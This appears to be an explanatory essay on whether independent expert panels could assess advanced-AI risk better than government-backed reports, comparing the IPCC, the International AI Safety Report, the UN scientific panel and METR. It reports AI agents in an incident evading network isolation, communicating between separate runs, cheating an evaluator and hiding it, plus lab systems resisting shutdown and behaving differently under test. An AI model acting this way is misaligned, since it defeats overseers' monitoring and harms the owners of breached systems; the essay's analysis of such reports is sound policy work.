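# Could independent expert panels assess the risks of advanced AI better than government-backed reports?

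## What is a non-governmental expert panel?

A non-governmental expert panel is a group of specialists who judge the evidence on a public question without any government appointing them or approving their findings. Such panels work in fields from nuclear weapons to health. After 2023, when governments began to sponsor scientific assessments of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), it became a practical question whether non-governmental panels could assess it too.

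There are two government-backed expert assessments of AI. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, world leaders asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. That request led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. The United Nations later created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts must report every year. It first met in March 2026. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, with the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

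Supporters of a non-governmental panel hope that it would publish sooner than government-backed reports and that its members would write more freely about catastrophic outcomes such as loss of control. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

### Assessment, evaluation, regulation, advocacy

An assessment is experts' judgement of what the existing evidence shows, written for people who must make decisions. The best-known producer of assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to read the published literature on climate change for the IPCC, which does no research of its own (IPCC, 2024). They use a defined vocabulary to show how certain they are of each finding, and thousands of other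 experts comment on the drafts.

An evaluation produces new evidence. Evaluators give an AI system tasks and record what it does, or they examine a company's safety practices directly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. One of its measures, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Why donate?* also describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

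Someone still has to interpret what such results mean outside the test. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. An assessment panel has to weigh a time horizon against that gap and against studies that point the other way. A panel that only reads also depends on evaluators, because it can know no more than other people have measured and published. Some reports combine testing and assessment. METR's Frontier Risk Report, written by professional evaluators, is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally.

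Unlike a regulator's decision, an assessment or evaluation has no legal force. For example, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955, estimates exposures to ionising radiation and their effects. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use these estimates to shape safety standards. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue that keeping these roles separate kept the committee trusted through periods of geopolitical tension. The drawback, they note, is that the committee has to rely on others to act on its findings.

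Expert panels are harder to distinguish from advocates, who start from a policy and gather evidence for it. The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report avoid this by not recommending policies. Non-governmental groups are often less strict. The International Panel on Fissile Materials states in *About IPFM* that its mission is to analyse the technical basis for policies to secure, consolidate and reduce stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the key ingredients of nuclear weapons. Its members therefore start with a goal, which probably affects which subjects they study but need not distort the inventory of the world's fissile material that they update each year. METR also states a starting belief, that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Readers should know about such commitments and check the work with them in mind, but should not dismiss it because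 of them.

### Independent of whom?

Almost every body that assesses AI calls itself independent, but the word means little unless readers know whom the body is independent of. They can find out by asking who requested the report, who chose the authors, who approved the text, and who paid for the work.

The IPCC shows why the four questions need separating, because governments are involved in all of them but scientists still write the chapters. Its member governments decide whether to produce a report and agree its outline before drafting begins. De Pryck, in *Governmental approval*, describes government ownership as building up throughout the process, not only at the end. According to the IPCC, authors are nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Bureau, a group of 34 scientists elected by the governments, and the Bureau then selects the author teams. *Politics of approval*,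 a book chapter on the same process, treats these nominations and the governments' review of drafts as important routes of influence.

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* distinguishes three levels of endorsement. In "approval", delegates discuss and agree a text line by line. In "adoption", they go section by section, and in "acceptance", they endorse a text as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through its wording. The Summary for Policymakers gets line-by-line approval, but the long chapters underneath it do not. The IPCC is funded by its two parent agencies, the UN climate convention and voluntary contributions from governments.

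The International AI Safety Report is organised differently. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first edition. Under those rules, the chair appoints the writers and decides the final scope and wording, while advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts.

| Body | Who asks for the report? | Who chooses the authors? | Who approves the text? | Who pays? |
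|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Member governments | A Bureau that governments elect, largely from official nominations | Governments: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | Two UN agencies, the UN climate convention and member governments; authors volunteer |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit; the UK commissioned it | The chair | The chair, after comments from government nominees | The UK government and Mila, a Quebec research institute, supply the secretariat |
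| UN AI panel | UN member states | The United Nations, on terms that member states negotiated | The panel's experts | UN bodies supply administrative support |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | The panel | The panel, whose members write the reports | The panel | Two US foundations; Princeton University supplies staff support |
| METR | METR, sometimes jointly with a company | METR | METR, within any terms it has agreed with a company | Donors, among them the UK AI Security Institute; a small EU contract; free use of companies' models |

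A body can be independent of governments in some ways and not in others. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report and the UK helps to run it, yet no government can remove a sentence from it. METR chooses its own staff and topics, but it accepts donations from a British government institute and does paid technical work for the European AI Office. A body is non-governmental if governments neither appoint its experts nor approve its findings, regardless of who funds it. METR meets this definition and the International AI Safety Report does not, although METR is a research organisation with employees rather than a panel in the strict sense.

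The Panel on Fissile Materials comes closest to full independence from governments. Two physicists, Frank von Hippel of Princeton and José Goldemberg of Brazil, launched it in January 2006, and it now has members from seventeen countries, seven of which have nuclear weapons. However, it depends on two donors for its funding. The Daily Princetonian's *University receives grant for panel on nukes* (2005) reported a founding grant of $2.2 million from the MacArthur Foundation, and Physics Today's *A disarmament agenda* put the panel's later funding at about $500,000 a year from that foundation and the Carnegie Corporation.

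In AI, independence also means independence from companies. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that states disagreed over how independent the UN panel should be from governments. The developing countries wanted a modest channel for official guidance and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any such channel. States widely agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its forty experts have their main jobs at large US technology firms. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs access to their models, and they provide a good deal of that access for free.

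### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An independent report can still fail to influence anyone. Researchers who study how science reaches decision-makers usually explain such failures by a lack of salience, credibility or legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) set out these three qualities, and a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made them widely known.

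Suppose a scientist advises an official. If the scientist answers a question the official never had, or answers it a year too late, the advice lacks salience, which is relevance to the choices the official actually faces. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official has to decide whom to believe and considers credibility, which is whether the information seems to meet standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. If a second official with different interests is involved, legitimacy also matters, which is whether both officials regard the process as fair and think their concerns were heard.

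All three qualities are perceptions. A minister who cannot check a calculation will judge it by the reputation of the people involved or the process they followed, and another minister may judge the same document differently. Cash and colleagues argue that a report must pass some threshold on each quality, so high credibility does not make up for too little legitimacy. In one of their examples, the Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that did not much interest its main audience, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. In another, participants from developing countries objected in the early years of the IPCC that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

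These qualities can conflict because steps that raise one can lower another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Excluding officials reduces that suspicion but may make the work less relevant. Widening the membership can make a process fairer but less focused. Line-by-line approval involves a similar trade-off. Velasco and colleagues credit it with securing political buy-in from 195 governments, but fault it for slowing the work and bringing political negotiation into scientific summaries. A non-governmental panel makes the opposite trade-off, since governments can't be accused of editing its text but have no stake in defending it.

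Involving officials and local people can improve both the science and the politics, because they sometimes know things that visiting experts do not.

The framework rests on case studies, more than thirty of them according to *Volcano alert level systems*. The 2002 paper draws its cases from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. In these fields, users can often see within a season or two whether the advice was good. Advice about a catastrophe that has never happened cannot be checked this way, so its readers will rely more on reputation and process. Cash and colleagues also do not say where the thresholds lie. The framework is much more useful for diagnosing why a report failed than for predicting which of two panels will succeed.

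### What people who govern AI need from an assessment

Assessing the risks of advanced AI requires current evidence. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Their February 2026 report draws on evidence published before December 2025. That delay is short compared with the IPCC's assessment cycles of six to seven years, but a few months can be enough to make a finding about AI capabilities out of date.

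They also need non-public information, meaning what a company knows but has not published about its models, their internal use and its safeguards. Climate assessors can work mainly from academic research, but in AI the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of the important information and have commercial reasons not to share it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a 2024 essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, compared with 15 from universities. It also reports that the share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% by 2022. Many of the people best able to judge the evidence therefore work for the companies being assessed.

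A panel also needs to say plainly how likely a catastrophe is, even when the evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They note that the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Expert surveys are of limited help because estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by decades or even centuries. If a panel waits for agreement, it will have nothing to tell a government about the outcomes that would matter most. To report on them sooner, it has to state a probability, in numbers or words, and admit how little evidence supports it. Velasco and colleagues observe that institutions have often rewarded certainty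 and discouraged open communication about risk, so this need may be the hardest for an official process to meet.

Finally, a panel needs governments to take its findings seriously. The IPCC's assessments became the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the governments that negotiated the agreement belonged to the IPCC, which had endorsed those assessments. A non-governmental panel on AI would start without any such commitment from governments. To get their attention, it would have to rely on its members' reputations or on an official body willing to take up its findings.

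## How independent are the government-backed reports on AI?

No government can edit either of the two government-backed reports on AI. This makes both more independent than the IPCC's summaries, whose wording delegates approve line by line, so a non-governmental panel would have a smaller advantage in independence than its supporters sometimes assume. Governments can still influence the work because they choose people, supply staff, pay for meetings and set deadlines.

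### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the UK government commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, to chair the report. The chair picks the writers and makes the final decisions on the text, so one government selected the person with the most power over the report, though it then gave up control over what he wrote.

For the second edition, Bengio led more than 30 writers from universities, think tanks and research nonprofits. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues say that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writers adopted comments where they thought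 it appropriate. A nominee from Brazil or China could point out a wrong figure or a missing study, but could not veto a finding.

Under the UK's procedures, contributors should try to reach consensus, but the report should explain where and why experts differ, and it can record dissenting views. An adviser who loses an argument can therefore ask to have their dissent recorded, which is a much weaker power than blocking a sentence.

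Bengio and colleagues list 32 countries and organisations that nominated advisers. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, is not among them. Since nominees can only comment, a government that doesn't nominate anyone gives up little influence over the text. The US absence may matter more for the report's legitimacy in Washington, where officials can dismiss it as other countries' work.

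The secretariat gives the UK less visible influence. Nine of its fourteen staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the other five work at Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio belongs to. The British Crown owns the copyright, and ministers from the UK and India wrote forewords. Staff who organise reviews and pass on comments can affect what the writers notice without editing the draft. There is no sign that they did so here, but a panel that wanted to be free of governments would need to hire its own staff.

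Companies also review the draft. The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society groups reviewed it as well. Company review helps catch errors about systems that outsiders know poorly. It also lets the companies under assessment dispute the findings before publication, although the writers can ignore their comments.

Bengio and his colleagues make no policy recommendations. They can describe how a safeguard works and how often it fails, but they leave ministers to decide whether to require it, which makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to support the same report. The writers also narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. Bengio says the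 change followed extensive consultation and makes the report a better complement to the UN panel's work.

### The UN panel

The idea for the UN panel came from the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the advisory body spent nearly a year studying gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a factual, scientific basis. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. In February 2026 it appointed the forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Their terms run until 11 February 2029, when governments will again have a say in who serves on the panel.

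Governments therefore have more power over who sits on this panel than over who writes the International AI Safety Report. Two of the panel's members are from the United States, despite American opposition, and two are from China.

Once appointed, the members have considerable protection. They serve in a personal capacity as "experts on mission", a UN legal status. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source, according to the panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel decides what goes into its reports and can publish a thematic brief, a short paper on one subject, whenever it thinks one is necessary.

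The UN panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so a catastrophe that began with autonomous weapons or AI in military command would fall largely outside it. A non-governmental panel could study these subjects if it could find the evidence. Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel must also be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat and raises money for it. Three people from the United Nations University help to edit and draft. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, which is meant to protect the panel's scientific independence. Nine rapporteurs come from elsewhere in the UN system, including its human rights office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and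 the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy whose money comes from the technology industry.

The two government-backed reports are also not fully independent of each other, although they have separate mandates. Bengio helps to lead both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. If the two reports agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two wholly separate groups of experts.

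### The preliminary report on catastrophic risk

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after meeting in person for three days and holding more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven fields, from science and health to human rights. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and the panel writes that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

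Some of the danger comes from people who misuse AI. The panel expects that advanced systems may let novices do harm in cybersecurity, biotechnology and other fields that used to require expertise. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons, the panel writes, but it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of this risk.

The panel begins its argument about loss of control with the spread of AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Developers check these systems largely by testing them, but a test is a poor guide if the system can recognise it and behave differently, or can hide what it is able to do. The panel cites evidence of both abilities. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Developers also reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters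 expect this to speed up progress, and the panel reasons that faster progress makes loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. It concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey their instructions.

This is plain language for a body that governments appointed, but it is less informative than it first sounds. Scientists can rarely guarantee how a complicated technology will behave, so a minister learns from these passages that experts cannot rule out a catastrophe, but not how likely they think one is. The panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy, but does not quantify that growth.

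The co-chairs were blunter in public. In the press release for the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Ressa as calling the risks to societies, security and "to our species" too high. A co-chair can say this without the consent of 39 colleagues. But the report represents a "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point in it.

The passages about the UN itself warrant more caution. The panel assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale. It describes a UN-based platform as a promising way to bring developers, governments and scientists together, and suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. The members may well believe all of this, but these are political judgements that favour the organisation supplying the panel's staff, and a panel based at a university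 would have less reason to make them.

### The critique by Tucker and Dignum

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They argued that the panel had not shown how it protects itself from either governments or industry. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel, and they did not doubt its members' integrity. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

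Money was one of their concerns. The panel names its donors but gives no amounts, does not separate cash from help in kind, and does not mention any conditions. A reader cannot tell whether Japan paid for one meeting or for half the budget. Tucker and colleagues also found it awkward that a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and companies should depend on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They proposed pooled contributions, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report. (Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it too has received money from the Omidyar Network.)

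They also objected that the panel had published no declarations of members' interests. Other bodies handle this in different ways:

- The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC collects confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews.

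The researchers recommended the most open of these systems, and the preliminary report supports their case. Its list of members gives each person's name and country but not their employer, so readers cannot tell from it which members work for technology companies. The International AI Safety Report at least lists its writers' affiliations, which show that Bengio also works at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. Anyone weighing his judgement of current training methods should know this, though it doesn't make that judgement wrong.

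Tucker and colleagues were less convincing when they accused the panel of playing down disagreement. The panel's chapter on economics gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages. It also contrasts American data, which show falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, with Danish data, which show almost no effect. The accusation is much more accurate about the panel's treatment of loss of control. The main passage on AI agents gives one view of the danger and does not say which experts on the panel, if any, think that view is exaggerated. A government deciding how seriously to take the warning would want to know how many members had doubts.

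The researchers also noted that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own products and then relies on evidence from developers or people close to them. This is truer of some figures than others. One of their examples, the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling, rests on METR's time horizons, and METR relies on AI companies for access but not for money. Other figures come more directly from industry. The number of weekly ChatGPT users comes from OpenAI, and the panel's account of what Anthropic's Mythos model can do in cybersecurity draws on work in which AI developers took part. The panel could hardly have avoided such evidence, because often nobody else has any, but it could have marked which figures came from the companies and how far outsiders had checked them.

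The last main complaint was that the panel had not explained its priorities. Tucker and colleagues thought the report gave too much prominence to catastrophic risk and the most advanced models and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, and they noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some well-known members. The imbalance is smaller than they suggest, since much of the report is about children's safety, human rights, neglected languages, jobs and unequal access to AI. But the panel did not explain how it chose or ranked its subjects, so readers cannot check whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the members' interests. A non-governmental panel made up mainly of AI safety researchers would face the same suspicion, probably with more justification.

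The critics wanted the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus, as well as its responses to outside experts and summaries of its meetings. They also asked for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside, and for a clear separation between the scientists and a secretariat whose parent office has its own policy aims. The panel could change its methods by itself, but Tucker and colleagues assigned the reforms of funding and conflict-of-interest rules to member states and the UN Secretariat. The experts therefore need help from those institutions to secure their independence from them.

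The critics had also asked whether governments could filter the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has since stated in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (21 September 2026), that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. This settles the formal question of who approves the text, but a UN office still runs the secretariat, and the critics had asked for the two to be separated.

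### The thematic brief on the Hugging Face incident

The September press release announced the panel's first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI between May and July 2026, and no human directed their individual steps. They got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems.

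The panel did not conduct its own investigation of the incident. The web page for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It mentions no interviews, internal logs or other non-public information. Much of this material had been public for almost four weeks, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dated 26 August, linked to the company's technical report and METR's. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief described around 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published these figures in August.

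Despite the General Assembly's backing, the panel seems to have had no better view of the facts in this case than any careful reader could have had. It had described the underlying problem in July, when it wrote that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, dpa-AFX reports, but they are free to decline.

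The panel added an interpretation. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage of the brief that distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent will often help. In the second, which researchers call misalignment, a capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Making that system better at planning can make matters worse, because it will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The panel put the incident in the second category because the agents worked together to cheat on the evaluation, a goal their developers had not given them.

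Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, quotes the panel's experts as calling the agents' conduct malicious because the agents had noted in their written reasoning that their actions were unauthorised, carried them out anyway and tried to conceal them. Bengio said that three long-predicted conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's press release went further, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

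A sceptic could accept every fact in the brief and conclude only that OpenAI needed better security around its tests. The panel itself writes that the default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel is more concerned about how companies train agents, because training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and then hide what they are doing. Bengio adds that this was not an isolated observation. The disagreement depends on how often such behaviour appears in other tests and whether changes in training remove it. Companies hold most of the records needed to settle this, so a panel limited to published sources can state the concern clearly but can't do much to resolve it.

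The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The panel adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The panel's mandate explains why the brief recommends no policies. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, as options for decision-makers. The mandate, as the panel describes it, does not prevent the forty scientists from stating a probability, so they appear to have chosen not to. They might well have made the same choice on a panel that no government had appointed.

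The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address and keep earlier versions available. At the end of September 2026, its website listed two publications, the preliminary report and this brief. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report is for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The panel can publish more briefs before then.

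## Do non-governmental panels work faster?

Non-governmental panels are not reliably faster than government-backed ones. The International Panel on Social Progress, a group of about 300 researchers that assessed the state of society as a whole, did not have to satisfy any governments. It still took about four years to produce its three-volume report, from its launch around 2014 to publication in 2018. The IPCC took about as long to produce the physical-science volume of its latest full assessment. Governments agreed on the outline in September 2017, and the volume came out in August 2021.

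Other non-governmental groups are much quicker. The Lancet Countdown, a research collaboration that tracks the effects of climate change on health, has published a report in the medical journal *The Lancet* every year since 2017. METR finished its pilot assessment of four AI companies in about three months.

Speed can mean how recent a report's evidence is when it is published, or how soon the next edition follows. A report that is current at publication can still become outdated if the next edition is years away.

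| Report | Government-backed? | Start of work to publication | Age of newest evidence at publication | Gap between editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, physical-science volume (2021) | Yes | About 4 years from the agreed outline | About 6 months | 6 to 7 years |
| International Panel on Social Progress (2018) | No | About 4 years | Varies by chapter | No regular cycle |
| Lancet Countdown | No | About 1 year | Often 10 months, because many figures are for the previous calendar year | 1 year |
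| International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Yes | About 1 year, including planning | About 2 months | 1 year, with two short updates in between |
| UN AI panel, preliminary report (July 2026) | Yes | 4 months from the first meeting | About 1 month | 10 months |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | No | About 3 months | About 2 months | Repeat tentatively planned for late 2026 |

The IPCC looks much better when judged by the age of its evidence at publication than by the gap between editions. Studies had to be accepted by the end of January 2021 to be cited, so the newest evidence was about six months old when the volume came out, but readers in 2026 still have to use that volume.

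Bengio's report came out on 3 February 2026, about nine weeks after its cut-off for evidence. METR took about as long, closing its assessment window on 16 March and publishing on 19 May, even though government nominees reviewed Bengio's report and no government reviewed METR's. METR's evidence was still more recent in one respect, because it tested models that companies were then using internally, whereas a published study usually describes systems that were already some months old when it appeared.

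### Where the time goes

Oweke attributes the length of the IPCC's cycle, and the three years a similar body for biodiversity needs, to their many layers of governments, elected officials and experts. Oweke adds that these long cycles give reviewers time to examine drafts extensively. Line-by-line approval is the most visible part of the process but takes little of the time. Delegates spent about two weeks approving the summary of the IPCC's 2021 volume. Most of the four years went on writing and reviewing chapters, which volunteers did alongside their other jobs.

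The Panel on Social Progress followed the IPCC's process but skipped government approval. Its authors were mostly academics with full-time posts, and its subject was even wider than the IPCC's. The Lancet Countdown avoids much of this work by updating a set of indicators, such as people's exposure to heatwaves, so its researchers don't have to decide each year what to measure or how to organise the report. However, a new danger may get little attention until somebody builds an indicator for it.

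Planning took up much of the year for the second International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues list advisers appointed for a planning phase from February to July 2025. That left about seven months for most of the drafting and several rounds of review. The same project worked faster on the two narrower "key updates" it issued between the annual editions. The second, published on 25 November 2025, dealt only with technical safeguards and risk management. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised its main findings in *Second key update* (2025), reporting that twelve companies had published safety frameworks that outsiders could not easily verify, and that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile. The project had the same government backing throughout, so the narrower scope is the most likely reason for the extra speed.

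The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote a broad report in 120 days, counting from its first meeting on 3 March 2026. The report had to be ready for a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. During those four months the members also had to settle their own working methods, which the resolution that created the panel had left open. They may have saved some time on translation, because only the executive summary is available in all six official UN languages, while the full report is available in English and French.

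Governments delayed the panel more before it started work than after. Its members first met 189 days after the General Assembly created it, so assembling the panel took longer than writing the report. A university or foundation could probably recruit forty experts faster, at least if it already had the money, but this would save time only on the first edition.

METR did not have to wait for an approval session, but it did have to wait for companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR staff first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. METR wrote the public version only after the companies had decided which of their non-public information it could disclose. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made small corrections in response. Neither METR nor the companies had a template for this process, so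 a repeat may go faster.

Scope and method therefore explain most of the differences in the table. Whether or not governments are involved, a small team with a narrow question can publish quickly, as can a larger one that updates the same measurements each year, but a panel that asks hundreds of volunteers to cover the whole subject will be slow.

### The Hugging Face incident

Comparisons between climate and AI reports are rough because the subjects are very different. The Hugging Face incident allows a closer comparison because a non-governmental group and a government-backed panel both wrote about it in the same summer.

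OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, published their findings 44 days after 13 July, and the UN panel published its brief after 70 days.

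The 26-day difference is weak evidence that independence from governments speeds up the work, because the two groups had different tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, to establish what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning to analyse. The UN panel interpreted the incident from published sources, including METR's report, so it could not have finished its brief in that form before METR published on 26 August.

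METR and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took almost the same time to publish after getting their main evidence. METR published 28 days after first arriving at OpenAI, and the panel published its brief 26 days after METR's report, its main evidence. The panel may well have begun drafting earlier, using what the companies had already disclosed. Diplomacy probably also influenced the release date, since the brief came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

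METR reported earlier mainly because OpenAI gave it access. A panel of professors without that access would have had to wait for METR's report, as the UN panel did. The UN panel was also more flexible than its origins might suggest. In July its members had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules among the likely subjects of their first briefs, but when the incident became public, they wrote about it first.

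### How quickly evidence about AI ages

Whether a two-month delay matters depends on how fast the subject is changing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the doubling time is steady, this length grows over any period by a factor of 2^(period ÷ doubling time).

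If an annual report's evidence is two months old at publication, it will be fourteen months old by the time the next edition comes out. The table shows how far time horizons would move in each case.

| Age of the evidence | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | about 1.2-fold | about 1.4-fold |
| 14 months | 4-fold | about 11-fold |

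A minister might read in the International AI Safety Report that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On the day of publication, the true figure might already be around 40 minutes. By the time the next edition appears a year later, it would be between two hours and nearly six, and a minister still relying on the old figure would be badly misinformed.

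This is an extrapolation, and the trend could slow or speed up. The range is also uncertain. A chart in the UN panel's report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months since October 2024, which would mean roughly 4-fold or 8-fold growth over fourteen months.

Time horizons also measure only one capability, the completion of software and research tasks under test conditions. An 11-fold increase would not make AI systems 11 times as dangerous, or 11 times as good at biology. News coverage can omit this limit. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story, reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, without mentioning software. Many findings in an assessment go out of date much more slowly than time horizon measurements. For example, if nobody outside a company can verify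 its safety commitments, that is likely to stay true until a law or an agreement changes it.

For capabilities, the gap between editions seems to matter more than production time. Cutting production from two months to one would reduce the age of the oldest evidence in use from fourteen months to thirteen. Publishing twice a year would reduce it to eight, and growth over eight months is about 2-fold to 4-fold. Short updates on the fastest-moving subjects would provide much of the same benefit without a second full report. Both government-backed bodies can already issue such updates, so a non-governmental panel would have to publish more often than they do to gain a clear advantage.

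### What a shorter review costs

Working fast leads to mistakes, and the UN panel's preliminary report contains some. Its only reference for its figure of 75% of developers' new code is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, so the figure probably describes one company rather than the industry. The panel's argument about loss of control relies partly on this figure. An outside reviewer who checked the reference would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. The report also has smaller errors, such as listing a study of flattering chatbots twice in a row in its references.

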